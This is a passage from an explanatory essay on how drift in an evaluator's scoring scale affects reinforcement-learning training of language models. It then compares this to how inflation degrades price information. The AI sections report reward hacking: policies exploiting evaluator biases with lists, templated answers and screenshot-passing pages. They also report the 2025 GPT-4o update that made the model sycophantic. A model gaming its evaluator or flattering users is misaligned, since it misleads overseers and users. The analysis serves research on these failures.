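$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL} \;=\; a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\text{KL}\right)$$

The $a$ in front has no influence on which policy is best. Multiplying the scores by $a$ is therefore equivalent to dividing the penalty's weight $\beta$ by $a$. The formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, gives the same result:

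$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{a r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/a)}$$

A shift still has no effect on the best policy.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives equal probability to two answers whose scores differ by 1 point. Under the best policy, the odds are $e^1$, about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the higher-scoring answer. If the evaluator's scale doubles, the gap becomes 2 points and the odds become $e^2$, about 7.4 to 1. The higher-scoring answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 73% to 88%.

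A stretch can even change which answer the policy gives most often, although the evaluator still ranks the answers the same way. Suppose there are two answers and the starting model favours the worse one by 5 to 1. Training on the original scale reduces the worse answer's share to 65%. Training on the doubled scale reduces it to 40%, so the policy now gives the better answer more often.

These numbers describe the best possible policy. A real run usually stops well short of it, so they are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Developers who train without a KL penalty do not have this problem.

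GRPO avoids it too, provided that the penalty stays outside the advantage, as it does in the usual formula. Normalisation then removes the stretch before the reward is combined with the penalty. If a developer instead subtracts the penalty from each score before normalising, the stretch still changes the balance. For example, if two answers score 7 and 5, with penalties of 3 and 0, the second leads by 5 to 4. If the scores double and the penalties stay the same, the first leads by 11 to 10, and normalising afterwards can't restore the original order.

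### Rankings within a group

Drift can bend the scale as well as shift or stretch it, for example by exaggerating differences between good answers and leaving the rest unchanged. If the drift applies a strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores, then $g(r_i) > g(r_j)$ exactly when $r_i > r_j$. Each answer therefore keeps its rank and still beats the same number of others in its group (its pairwise wins).

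Group normalisation offers less protection against bending. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) proves that GRPO's advantages always come in the same order as the scores, but their sizes and signs depend on how the scores are spaced. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the normalised scores with ranks. The best answer in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The table compares the three treatments on the group from earlier, first after the change to $1.5r + 3$ and then after a drift that turns the 8 into a 20.

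| Scores | Mean subtracted | Group normalisation | Ranks (GOPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 6, 9, 12, 15 | −4.5, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |
| 2, 4, 6, 20 | −6, −4, −2, 12 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −2, −0.67, 0.67, 2 |

In the last row, group normalisation gives the third answer a negative advantage, so training now makes that answer less likely, when previously it made it more likely. The answer's rank-based advantage doesn't change.

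Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose four answers score 2.00, 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02. Group normalisation gives the last three nearly identical advantages of about 0.58. Ranks give them −0.67, 0.67 and 2, so training discourages the answer scoring 7.00 and strongly encourages the one scoring 7.02. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a gap of 0.02 means the higher-scoring answer has only a 50.5% chance of being preferred. Choi and colleagues regard the amplification of small differences as an advantage of their method, but it is only an advantage if the evaluator gets those differences right. They argue that reward models rank answers more reliably than they measure the gaps between them. That seems a fair reason to distrust the exact size of a gap, but it is less clear that it justifies treating gaps of 0.02 and 5 as the same.

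Ignoring the size of the gaps between rewards did little harm in their experiments. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarisation and chat, with eight answers per prompt, and used GPT-5 to compare the results with those of GRPO at the same training step. The rank-trained models mostly won between 50% and 60% of the comparisons. The benefit was steadier on summarisation, while on chat some checkpoints fell below 50%. The reward models were fixed, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well training on ranks works when the evaluator drifts.

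Some of the benefit may come from the larger size of the advantages rather than from ranking. With eight answers, the rank-based advantages are about 1.3 times as large as GRPO's in root mean square, and a constant factor of 1.3 acts like a KL penalty that is 1.3 times weaker. Choi and colleagues do report that their policies moved away from the starting model faster. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the starting model, instead of after equal numbers of training steps, would better separate the two explanations.

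Using ranks doesn't help if drift reorders the answers. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for translation, warns that any inversion of the ranking within a group misleads GRPO's update. A method based on ranks would preserve the inversion.

The guarantees in this section apply to answers to one prompt that are compared at the same time and scored on the same scale. A shift in the scale does not affect these comparisons, and neither does a stretch if the algorithm normalises the scores within the group. The scale can be completely different for the next prompt or at the next training step. But if a developer replaces the evaluator when it has scored only half of a group, the two halves are on different scales, and neither subtracting the mean nor ranking the answers will correct the mismatch.

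## When relative scores mislead or stop informing

Shifts and stretches in the reward scale keep the answers to a prompt in the right order, and group normalisation removes both. Other kinds of drift erase or reverse the differences between answers, and normalising the final scores can't undo that. Even a plain shift causes errors when a developer compares scores from before and after it.

### Scores at the ceiling

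Suppose a judge scores answers on a scale that stops at 10, and it becomes 5 points more lenient. Four answers that used to score 2, 4, 6 and 8 would score 7, 9, 11 and 13 without the cap, but with it they score 7, 9, 10 and 10. The best two answers now tie, and their advantages under group normalisation change from 0.45 and 1.34 to 0.82 each, so training pushes the second-best answer harder than before and the best one less. If the judge becomes 8 points more lenient instead of 5, all four answers score 10, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

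When scores bunch together without tying, the judge's noise can outweigh differences in quality. Suppose quality differences give the scores in a group a standard deviation of 2, and the judge's inconsistency adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 94% of the variance. If compression shrinks the standard deviation due to quality to 0.2 and the noise stays at 0.5, quality accounts for only 14%. Group normalisation gives the advantages the same overall size in both cases, so the policy keeps taking full-sized steps even when noise largely determines their direction.

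Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2026), in *CogEvol*, describe a judge whose scores had bunched up in this way. They used GRPO to train models that turn a course brief into a slide or an interactive web page, and a vision-language model judged screenshots of the pages. With no description of what an ordinary or a good page looks like, the judge's scores piled up near the top of a five-point scale. The team rewrote the prompts to describe the levels, then compared the old and new prompts on the same pages. These are the results for 500 pages by Qwen3.8-27B, the model they started from:

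| Criterion | Mean, old prompts | Mean, new prompts | Scored 4 or 5, old | Scored 4 or 5, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3.84 | 2.92 | 59% | 29% |
| Readability | 4.19 | 3.30 | 84% | 41% |
| Aesthetics | 4.49 | 3.28 | 92% | 47% |
| Following instructions | 4.60 | 3.52 | 94% | 52% |
| Teaching value | 4.24 | 3.49 | 89% | 59% |
| Scientific correctness | 4.88 | 3.54 | 97% | 65% |

For scientific correctness, 91% of the pages had full marks under the old prompts and 3% under the new ones.

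Lower averages alone could just mean a stricter judge. The rank correlation with human ratings of 128 pages is better evidence, and it rose from 0.672 to 0.741. Tu and colleagues point out that lowering every score by the same amount could not have improved the correlation. It also rose with an older model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge, though only from 0.687 to 0.716.

There are two reasons to discount this gain somewhat. First, the team used the same measure of agreement to choose among candidate prompts, which inflates the winning prompt's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge prompt that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. Second, the correlation pools pages from eight briefs and two models of very different ability, while GRPO only compares pages that one model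 wrote for one brief. A judge could separate the strong model's pages from the weak model's and still give nearly equal scores to the pages in a training group.

The compression in *CogEvol* came from the wording of a prompt and appeared in the judge's scores on a fixed set of pages. Compression can also develop during a run while the evaluator stays the same. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models on writing and roleplay and found that, under fixed scorers, later answers received a narrower range of scores and became harder to tell apart. The paper distinguishes two causes. The criteria may be too generic to express the differences between answers, in which case a developer should refine them, or the scorer may be giving different answers similar scores, in which case the scoring method needs to change.

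Another possibility is that the answers really are alike. Tu and colleagues restricted their training briefs to those written by a single model, hoping to reduce noise. The eight slides in each group then got similar scores, the advantages approached zero, and within 200 steps the model was worse than before reinforcement learning. Going back to briefs in several styles fixed the problem. Zero advantages should stall a model, not make it worse, so something else must have caused the decline, possibly judge noise in the groups whose scores still varied.

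The team also adds a random amount of up to 0.03 to each slide's advantage, so that identical scores still produce a gradient. This keeps the weights changing, but the random amounts are unrelated to quality, so they can't recover the information lost in the tie.

### Criteria whose scales drift apart

When a reward adds up several criteria, drift can reverse the order of the totals even if the order on each criterion stays the same. Suppose answer A scores 7 for helpfulness and 3 for safety, while answer B scores 4 and 5. A wins 10 to 9. If the safety scale doubles, A gets 7 + 6 = 13 and B gets 4 + 10 = 14, so B wins.

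A leads by 3 points on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety. If drift multiplies helpfulness scores by $a_h$ and safety scores by $a_s$, A's overall lead becomes

$$3a_h - 2a_s$$

which is positive as long as $a_s$ is less than 1.5 times $a_h$. Doubling both scales gives 20 to 18, and A still wins. A shift in one criterion cancels out completely. If every safety score rises by 4, A wins by 14 to 13.

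A shift is harmless only while the scores stay below the ceiling. If helpfulness scores rise by 5 on a ten-point scale, B's 4 becomes 9, but A's 7 stops at 10. A's lead on helpfulness shrinks from 3 points to 1, and A loses on total score, 13 to 14. A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores, so it loses influence when its scores bunch together, even if its weight stays the same.

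Tu and colleagues had this problem when training a policy to generate slides. A judge's content score made up 60% of the reward, and programmed layout rules made up the other 40%. A bug in how coordinates were handled weakened the signal from the rules, even though their official weight stayed at 40%. The policy improved content at the expense of layout. At the worst point, the content score was up by 0.46, the layout score was down by 0.31, and 45% of slides had severely broken layouts. The two scores rose together only after the team repaired the rules.

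As in the earlier translation example, correcting this kind of imbalance means normalising each criterion before adding them up.

The balance between reward signals also changes when developers add a new one. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training combined many reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes in the update, taken together, had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

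This was a change in the mix of rewards, not scale drift, since OpenAI added the signal deliberately and doesn't report that any existing scale moved. But the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward and 3 points lower on user ratings. In a weighted average of the two, the flattering answer wins once user ratings have more than 40% of the weight.

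It is unclear how much the new signal contributed, because OpenAI gives no weights and the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Offline evaluations and a small user trial also looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the overall result could improve even if the balance got worse.

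### Answers that the evaluator overrates

If an evaluator gives a large enough bonus for bulleted lists, it scores some worse answers above better ones, and the training update then favours the worse answers.

This can begin with a few unusual answers and spread, because every update makes the overrated kind more common. Once every answer in a group contains a list, the bonus raises all their scores equally and cancels out. Training then neither rewards nor discourages lists, so the policy keeps producing them, and further training rewards whatever else the evaluator overrates.

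Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised against a proxy, either with PPO or by sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

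If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and its training data. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. In their PPO experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

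Could ordinary noise in the proxy explain the decline? Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among answers with a proxy score of $\hat{x}$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. The observed fall must therefore come from a different kind of error, such as noise with occasional extreme values or a systematic bias toward certain kinds of answer.

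The same pattern appears in methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve above also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem.

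*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same rise and fall with AI judges and rubrics. The paper trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. In a second experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

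A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve by a constant, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a stronger judge whose own errors changed as the policy changed could still produce the divergence. Their other evidence supports the simpler explanation. Late in training, the model's answers became repetitive and template-like, as would be expected if the policy had learned an easy way to satisfy generic criteria such as "well-organized". Leaving out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. All the answers in a group were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

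The *CogEvol* project provides a more controlled example. Its early reward for web pages relied on screenshots, which can't show whether a game responds to the player. In one run, games made up a third of the training batch, and their score fell by 12.1 points. The team then added a program that operates each page's controls, and gave a score of zero to pages that didn't respond at all. They retrained from the same starting point on the same data, and the score for games rose by 5.8 points. Since only the reward had changed, the reliance on screenshots almost certainly caused the earlier drop.

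A larger model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 for games under the new reward, while its counterpart trained on the new reward scored 57.6. The comparison favours the counterpart because it was trained on the same reward used to score it. Human testers also found fewer unusable pages after the change (3 out of 30, compared with 6 out of 24), but the samples were small and the prompts differed.

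More human comparisons should make a reward model harder to exploit, but the benefit may grow very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

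$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sqrt{2 \log N}$. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

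They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was clearly slow. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced, and did not train a policy on the scores.

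The theory explains why improvement stops but not why it reverses. In the proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy's scores are the best possible estimates given the comparisons, so optimising them further can never lower expected quality. Optimising against a real reward model can lower it, because real reward models give confident scores even to answers unlike any in their training data.

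### Scores from different dates

A simple shift in the evaluator's scale can mislead when the scores being compared come from different dates. Suppose a stored answer scored 6 last month, and the evaluator has since become 3 points more lenient. A new answer that would have scored 4 on the old scale now scores 7, so it beats the stored answer despite being 2 points worse. Scoring the stored answer again would give it a 9 and restore the right order.

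This error can occur whenever a developer stores scores for later use. For example, developers often improve a model by saving its best answers and training on them again. If the evaluator becomes more lenient, recent answers will displace better ones from earlier in the run. If it becomes stricter, old answers will stay in the collection after the policy has surpassed them. If a developer pairs an old answer with a new one and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, the same error would produce a wrong training label.

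PPO's value function also carries old scores forward. The earlier result, that a shift only adds noise on the first pass, assumes that each advantage is the full outcome minus the prediction. Many implementations instead use an estimate that gives less weight to outcomes further ahead. Suppose the weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each token, and the evaluator suddenly adds 3 points to every answer. Until the value function catches up, a token that ends the answer immediately gets the full 3 points of undeserved advantage, while a token followed by 20 more gets only about 1.1. The policy would learn to write shorter answers for a while, although the way the evaluator scores length hasn't changed. If the evaluator became stricter instead, the policy would learn to write longer ones.

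Fixed pass marks are also vulnerable to drift. A team might keep only answers that score at least 8, or stop training once the average reaches that level. If scores then shift up by 3, answers that used to score 5 would pass. The *CogEvol* figures show how much the judge's prompts can change the pass rate. With a pass mark of 4 for aesthetics, 92% of the 500 pages would have passed under the old prompts and 47% under the new ones.

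A change of scale can also make progress look like decline. Before the *CogEvol* team made its reward for web pages stricter, its larger model scored 73.2 after initial training on example pages. The finished model scored 63.7 under the stricter reward, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model 9.5 points worse. But the earlier model scores only 61.2 under the stricter reward, so reinforcement learning improved it by 2.5 points. Tu and colleagues therefore never compare scores from different versions of a reward, and they rescore every earlier model when the reward changes.

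As a similar precaution, Li and colleagues score the same recent answers with both the old and new reward systems before switching. To compare different reward models, Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled them. These adjustments remove only differences in offset and scale.

Developers also compare scores across time when they choose which version of a model to release. They typically save copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and pick the one with the best score. If the evaluator has become more lenient, the latest checkpoint has an unfair advantage. Rescoring all the checkpoints with one evaluator removes that advantage, but it doesn't help if that evaluator overrates what the policy has learned to do. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the training judge scored every checkpoint with the same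 model and the same full rubrics. Its scores would still have led a developer to choose a checkpoint from near step 600, although the stronger judge rated the one from around step 240 best.

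## What inflation does to the information in prices

Inflation is a general rise in prices, and it means that money measures value on a scale that changes over time. A loaf that cost £2 some years ago may cost £3 today, although it takes the same flour and labour to bake, because a pound buys less of almost everything. Economists distinguish a good's price in money from its relative price, which is its price measured against other goods. If a loaf costs £2 and a coffee costs £4, the relative price of a coffee is two loaves, and it stays at two loaves if both prices rise by half.

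### What relative prices convey

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic economic account of why relative prices matter. It argues against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, so a planning office could not collect it as statistics.

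Hayek uses tin as an example. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a source of supply disappears. Tin becomes more expensive, so firms use less of it, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and their users also cut back. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know why it became scarcer. A firm only needs to know how much harder tin has become to get compared with the other things it could use, and it can see that from the relative price.

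Hayek didn't claim that these adjustments are perfect. He noted that the price system conveys information less well as prices become more rigid, although firms can still adjust other terms of a contract.

### Inflation as a change of units

Suppose every price, wage, bank balance and debt doubles overnight, and everybody knows it. A loaf now costs £4 and a coffee £8. Someone who earned £20 an hour now earns £40, so an hour's work still buys ten loaves. Nobody has a reason to buy, work or produce differently. Debts and savings have to double too, because otherwise borrowers would gain at the expense of lenders.

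David Hume made this argument in a 1752 essay, which Robert Lucas (1996) quotes in his *Nobel Lecture*. Hume compared having more money in circulation to keeping a merchant's accounts in Roman numerals, which take more characters than Arabic ones to record the same trade. Lucas supports the long-run version of the claim with data on 110 countries from 1960 to 1990. The correlation between a country's average money growth and its average inflation was 0.95, and prices rose roughly one for one with money. Money growth had no visible relation to output growth, though Lucas adds that other data sets give more mixed results. Thirty-year averages also can't show whether relative prices became distorted during that time.

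Steady inflation that everybody foresees is close to Hume's change of units. In his own Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), Milton Friedman considered a country where everyone expects prices to rise by 20% a year. Wage contracts would add 20% a year and lenders would charge 20 percentage points more interest, so real wages and real interest rates would be the same as with no inflation. Some costs would remain. For example, people would hold less cash because it would lose value. But this is a cost of holding money and doesn't come from anyone misreading a price.

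### One price with two possible causes

Inflation is harder to deal with when people can't tell how much of it there is. Suppose a furniture maker finds that chairs are selling for 10% more than she expected. If this is because people want more chairs, the relative price of chairs has risen and she should make more. If all prices have risen by 10%, her extra income won't buy anything more and she should carry on as before. She knows today's price of chairs, but she only gradually learns the prices of the things she buys.

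Lucas built a model of this problem in 1972. It developed an idea of the economist Edmund Phelps, who imagined producers scattered over many islands. Each producer knows the price on her own island but not the average price across the others, where the goods she wants come from. Parker (2019), in *Aggregate Supply with Imperfect Information*, a chapter of an economics coursebook, explains the calculation she faces. The surprise in her price, $x$, is the sum of a general movement, $g$, and a local one, $\ell$:

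$$x = g + \ell$$

Estimating $\ell$ when only $x$ is visible is called signal extraction. Suppose the two movements are independent, each averages zero, and she credits a share $k$ of any surprise to the local part. Her average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - kx)^2\big] = (1-k)^2\,\text{var}(\ell) + k^2\,\text{var}(g)$$

A large $k$ makes her mistake general movements for local ones, and a small $k$ makes her overlook local movements that are real. The error is smallest when

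$$k = \frac{\text{var}(\ell)}{\text{var}(\ell) + \text{var}(g)}$$

This is the local part's share of the total variance. The table gives its value when the local variance is 1. The last column gives the average squared error that remains even when she uses the best $k$.

| Variance of general movements | Share credited to the local part | Her estimate of the local rise after a 10% surprise | Remaining error |
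|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.9 |

When the general variance is 9, she is right to ignore most of the movement in her price, since most of it is inflation. But she also ignores most of any real change in demand. If her price rises by 10% only because people want more chairs, she responds as if the local rise were 1%. Parker gives this weaker response as one reason why unpredictable inflation is undesirable.

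When the general variance is 1, the opposite mistake matters more. Suppose the central bank unexpectedly expands the money supply and all prices rise by 10%. Every producer attributes half of the rise to her own market and makes more, so total output goes up. It falls back once producers learn what happened. Lucas offered this to explain why an increase in money might stimulate production only temporarily, as Hume had also believed.

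The average rate of inflation doesn't appear in the formula, because $x$ measures only the part of the price rise that the producer didn't expect. In this model, the harm therefore comes from the unpredictability of inflation, not its level. If prices rise by exactly 50% every year and everybody knows it, the general variance is zero and she can attribute every surprise to her own market. If inflation averages only 2% but has a variance of 9, she can attribute just a tenth of a surprise to her own market.

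Some historical evidence supports distinguishing expected from unexpected changes in money growth. Lucas describes Thomas Sargent's study of four European countries that ended hyperinflations after the First World War. Money growth fell enormously, but none had an unusually large fall in output. Sargent argued that people had probably anticipated the change and expected the reforms to last. By contrast, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found that every major American depression between 1867 and 1960 came with a large contraction of the money supply.

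### Whether sellers really confuse the two

Lucas's model predicts that in countries where inflation is more volatile, sellers discount a rise in their own price more, so a boost to total spending raises output less. Lucas found this pattern in 1973, and other economists later found it in larger sets of countries. But the pattern could also arise because firms in countries with volatile inflation change their prices more often, so extra spending raises prices before it can affect output.

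More direct tests gave the model less support. If sellers produce more because unexpected price rises mislead them, those surprises should explain much of the variation in output. Studies in 1976 and 1979 found that they explain only a small part. Lucas accepts in his lecture that monetary surprises seem to have real effects, but not through the price surprises in his model. He also concedes that current money supply figures are not hard to find, which makes prolonged confusion about the money supply difficult to explain.

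Hellwig and Venkateswaran (2024), in *Dispersed Information, Nominal Rigidities and Monetary Business Cycles*, question whether a firm needs to separate the two causes. The firms in their model observe their own sales and the wages they pay. If they can change prices freely, they can work out their costs and revenues from these observations and set the same prices as they would with full information. They can respond correctly to a general rise in prices without knowing that it has occurred. Hellwig and Venkateswaran call this the Hayekian benchmark because the firms need so little knowledge to act correctly.

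The benchmark is harder to reach when firms can't change their prices at will. A firm that must set its price for the coming year has to forecast its costs, and the forecast may depend on why costs have changed. If general cost increases are permanent but local ones usually fade within months, a firm that mistakes a general increase for a local one will raise its price too little. With sticky prices, the benchmark holds only if both kinds of change are equally persistent and no firm's best price depends on what other firms charge.

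In versions of the model that Hellwig and Venkateswaran fitted to data on individual prices, the missing information made little difference in the first two or three quarters after a monetary shock but slowed price adjustment more at longer horizons. They assumed that firms never learn about monetary conditions from any other source, so the effect in a real economy is probably smaller. The signal-extraction formula correctly solves the problem Lucas posed, but its practical importance depends on whether sellers face that problem. The evidence suggests that sellers can often learn what they need in other ways.

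### Why high inflation tends to be volatile inflation

Friedman's lecture applied the argument to the price system as a whole. He pointed out that people need to know relative prices but see prices in dollars or pounds. They can easily work out relative prices if the general price level is stable or rises at a steady rate. Volatile inflation makes this harder, like noise jamming a radio broadcast. At the extreme, prices in the national currency become almost useless, and people turn to another currency or to barter.

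This argument also concerns volatility, but Friedman thought the level of inflation mattered indirectly. Countries with higher inflation had tended to have more variable inflation, and he gave a political reason for it. High inflation usually results from other policies, such as increases in public spending, rather than from a deliberate choice. When inflation surges, voters demand action, and the government clamps down but later reverses course. Suppose the standard deviation of general price movements rises from 1 to 3 as average inflation rises from 2% to 10%. The variance then rises from 1 to 9, and in Lucas's formula the share of a surprise that a seller attributes to her own market falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

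Volatile inflation also causes trouble through contracts and regulation. Firms and workers sign long agreements assuming that prices will be fairly stable, and it takes years to replace these with shorter or inflation-linked ones. Governments often respond to inflation with price controls, which distort relative prices directly.

Friedman suspected that volatile inflation also raises unemployment, but he called this a conjecture and was surer that volatile inflation makes an economy less efficient. In the seven industrial countries he examined, average inflation rose from 4.1% in 1966–70 to 9.3% in 1971–75, and average unemployment rose from 2.2% to 2.9%. The oil crisis hit all seven in the second period, so the figures can't show that inflation raised unemployment. Walsh (1997) notes in *Nobel Views on Inflation and Unemployment* that the relation reversed in the early 1980s, when inflation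 fell and recessions followed.

### Prices that change at different times

Even perfectly foreseen inflation distorts relative prices if firms change their prices at different times. Suppose two shops sell the same chair and have the same costs, and both know that inflation will be 10% a year. Shop A sets its price every January and shop B every July. Each chooses a price that will be right on average over the following twelve months, so the price starts about 5% too high and ends about 5% too low. The different dates alone make A's chair about 5% more expensive than B's from January to June and about 5% cheaper from July to December.

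Customers respond to these differences anyway. They buy too much from whichever shop has the older price, although its chairs cost just as much to make. Adam, Alexandrov and Weber (2026), in *The Misallocation Costs of Inflation*, derive a formula for what this costs an economy. If we leave out random changes in firms' profit margins, which add a second term, the loss of productivity is approximately

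$$L \approx \frac{\theta}{2}\,\text{var}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the gap between a product's actual price and the price the firm would charge if it could change prices at any moment. The gap is in logarithms, so 0.05 means about 5%. The elasticity $\theta$ is the percentage by which sales of a product fall when its relative price rises by 1%. A given price gap misdirects customers more when they switch more readily between products.

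The loss depends on how firms time their price changes. Suppose $\theta$ is 5 and inflation is 10%. If every firm changes its price once a year and the dates are spread evenly, the gaps are spread evenly between −5% and 5%, and the loss is about 0.2%. If firms instead change prices at random times, still once a year on average, some prices are several years out of date, and the loss is about 2.5%.

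A firm could instead change its price whenever the gap reaches 5%. Economists call this state-dependent pricing and usually explain it by a menu cost, the expense of changing a price. At 10% inflation, such a firm behaves like one with an annual schedule, and the loss is again 0.2%. If inflation doubles to 20%, the firm changes its price twice a year, so the gaps get no wider and the loss stays the same. With a fixed annual schedule, the gaps would double and the loss would rise to 0.8%. How much damage high inflation does through this channel therefore depends on whether firms respond by changing prices more often.

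The least harmful rate of inflation need not be zero. Many products become cheaper relative to others over their lifetime, as a television does once newer models appear. If the relative price of a television should fall by 3% a year, 3% inflation produces that fall without the shop changing the price tag. With no inflation, the shop would have to keep cutting the price.

### Today's price as a guide to tomorrow's

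Shoppers who can switch shops every week may not mind staggered prices, since they can go wherever the price hasn't gone up yet. But someone choosing a supplier for years, such as a restaurant that needs a wholesaler, cares about future prices and uses today's price to predict them. Laurence Ball and David Romer analysed this case in *Inflation and the Informativeness of Prices* (2003).

The two shops from earlier show how inflation can mislead such a customer. Suppose shop A has lower costs, so its prices average 3% less than B's. With 10% inflation, the staggered dates make A 5% more expensive in the first half of the year and 5% cheaper in the second. Overall, A looks 2% more expensive until June and 8% cheaper after that. A customer who compares prices in March wrongly picks B and may stay with it for years. With 2% inflation, the staggered dates shift the difference by only 1%. A then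 looks 2% cheaper in the first half of the year and 4% cheaper in the second, so the customer chooses correctly in any month.

In Ball and Romer's model, inflation raises firms' margins as well as causing individual mistakes. Customers who know that current prices are a poor guide give them less attention, so a firm gains fewer long-term customers by cutting its price. This can happen even when inflation is predictable. Customers could correct for inflation if they knew when each shop had last changed its price, but they seldom do.

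### What data on individual prices show

In standard models with randomly timed price changes, raising inflation from 0% to 10% reduces welfare, through staggered pricing, ten times as much as the ordinary ups and downs of output do. *The Elusive Costs of Inflation* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2018) reports this result and tests it with data on individual American prices going back to the high inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

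Nakamura and colleagues couldn't observe the gap between each price and its ideal level, so they looked at the size of price changes instead. If inflation moves prices further from their ideal levels, firms should make larger changes when they adjust. The researchers found no sign that price changes were larger during the high inflation. We would expect this if firms kept the gaps small by adjusting more often. Using a menu-cost model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated the losses from inflation at essentially zero.

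Using the prices behind the British consumer price index, Klaus Adam, Andrey Alexandrov and Henning Weber reached a different conclusion in *Inflation distorts relative prices* (2024). They found that inflation above or below the best rate for a product is associated with distortions in that product's relative price. They avoid estimating price gaps by using differences in how products' relative prices should change over time. For example, inflation of 2% is 2 points too high for a product whose relative price should stay constant, and 3 points too low for one whose relative price should fall by 5% a year. If such deviations distort prices, a product's price should vary more around its own trend the further inflation is from the best rate for that product.

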